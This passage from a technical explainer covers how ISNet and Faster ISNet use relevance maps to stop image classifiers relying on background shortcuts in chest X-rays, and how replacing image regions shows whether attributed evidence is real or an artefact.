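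On COVID-19 X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, ISNet scored 0.773, the standard classifier scored 0.546, and a system that cut out the lungs before classifying them scored 0.645. On tuberculosis X-rays from outside sources, ISNet scored 0.738 and the standard classifier scored 0.566. On tuberculosis X-rays from the same sources as the training data, however, ISNet scored 0.974, slightly below the standard classifier's score of over 0.985. We would expect a network that has stopped using a shortcut to do slightly worse than the standard classifier on X-rays from its training sources and much better on X-rays from elsewhere.

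The attribution rule also matters during training. ISNet uses the epsilon rule in all but the first layer. When the researchers used gradient times input instead, the dog results barely changed, but the network trained on COVID-19 X-rays with added shapes did worse on X-rays without them, and its score fell from 0.775 to 0.544. The dog network had 19 layers and the X-ray network had 121, so the extra noise in deeper networks may explain the difference.

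The *Faster ISNet* paper explains why penalising positive relevance isn't enough. Suppose a network scores "cat" at 3 and "dog" at 4, and a mark in the background then lowers "dog" to 2, which changes the answer to "cat". The mark has no relevance in the map for "cat" because it didn't affect that score. Its relevance in the map for "dog" is −2, but the z-plus rule would remove that negative value. Neither z-plus map therefore shows the mark, although it changed the answer, and amplification can't reveal it because its relevance is zero in both maps.

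Adding up the maps for all classes can also hide a mark. If the mark raises the "cat" score by 2 and lowers the "dog" score by 2, its total is zero. One version of Faster ISNet therefore penalises two combined maps, one from the epsilon rule and one from the z-plus rule. The z-plus map shows positive background evidence that would cancel out in the epsilon map, while the epsilon map can show the negative evidence.

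### Replacing the suspected region

Replacing a region and measuring the output can show whether the region is an artefact or something the network uses. The original and amplified heatmaps of the unchanged image are first rescaled to the same total, and the sum of the region's relevance in each map is the predicted fall in output. In the example with 60% background evidence, the original map correctly predicts a fall of 6 when the background is removed, while the squared map predicts only 1.3.

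The test of the aeroplane strips is a good model for the rest of the check. Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the copied borders in several ways, including mirrored image content, plain sky blue, a random plain colour and random noise, and also tried cropping the photograph instead of extending it. Every change lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it the most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. Noise also removed the relevance from the borders, while the centre of the maps stayed almost the same. As with the watermark, they also tested the reverse, and adding strips of a suitable plain colour to photographs without aeroplanes raised the aeroplane score.

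It helps to replace a region of the same size elsewhere in the image as a control, and to record the runner-up class as well as the winner. The result can then be compared with both maps:

| Region in the original map | Region in the amplified map | Output after replacement | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak at each pixel | Almost gone | Changes a lot | Amplification hid evidence the network uses |
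| Weak at each pixel | Almost gone | Hardly changes | Amplification removed noise |
| Strong | More prominent | Changes a lot | The network uses the region |
| Strong | More prominent | Hardly changes | An artefact, cancelling contributions or backup evidence elsewhere |

The last row needs another test because a region can matter even if replacing all of it doesn't change the output. If its contributions cancel, like those of the grass and the fence, replacing its parts separately will reveal them. If another region holds backup evidence, the test has to replace both regions together. If neither kind of replacement changes the output, the strong relevance probably came from the attribution method.
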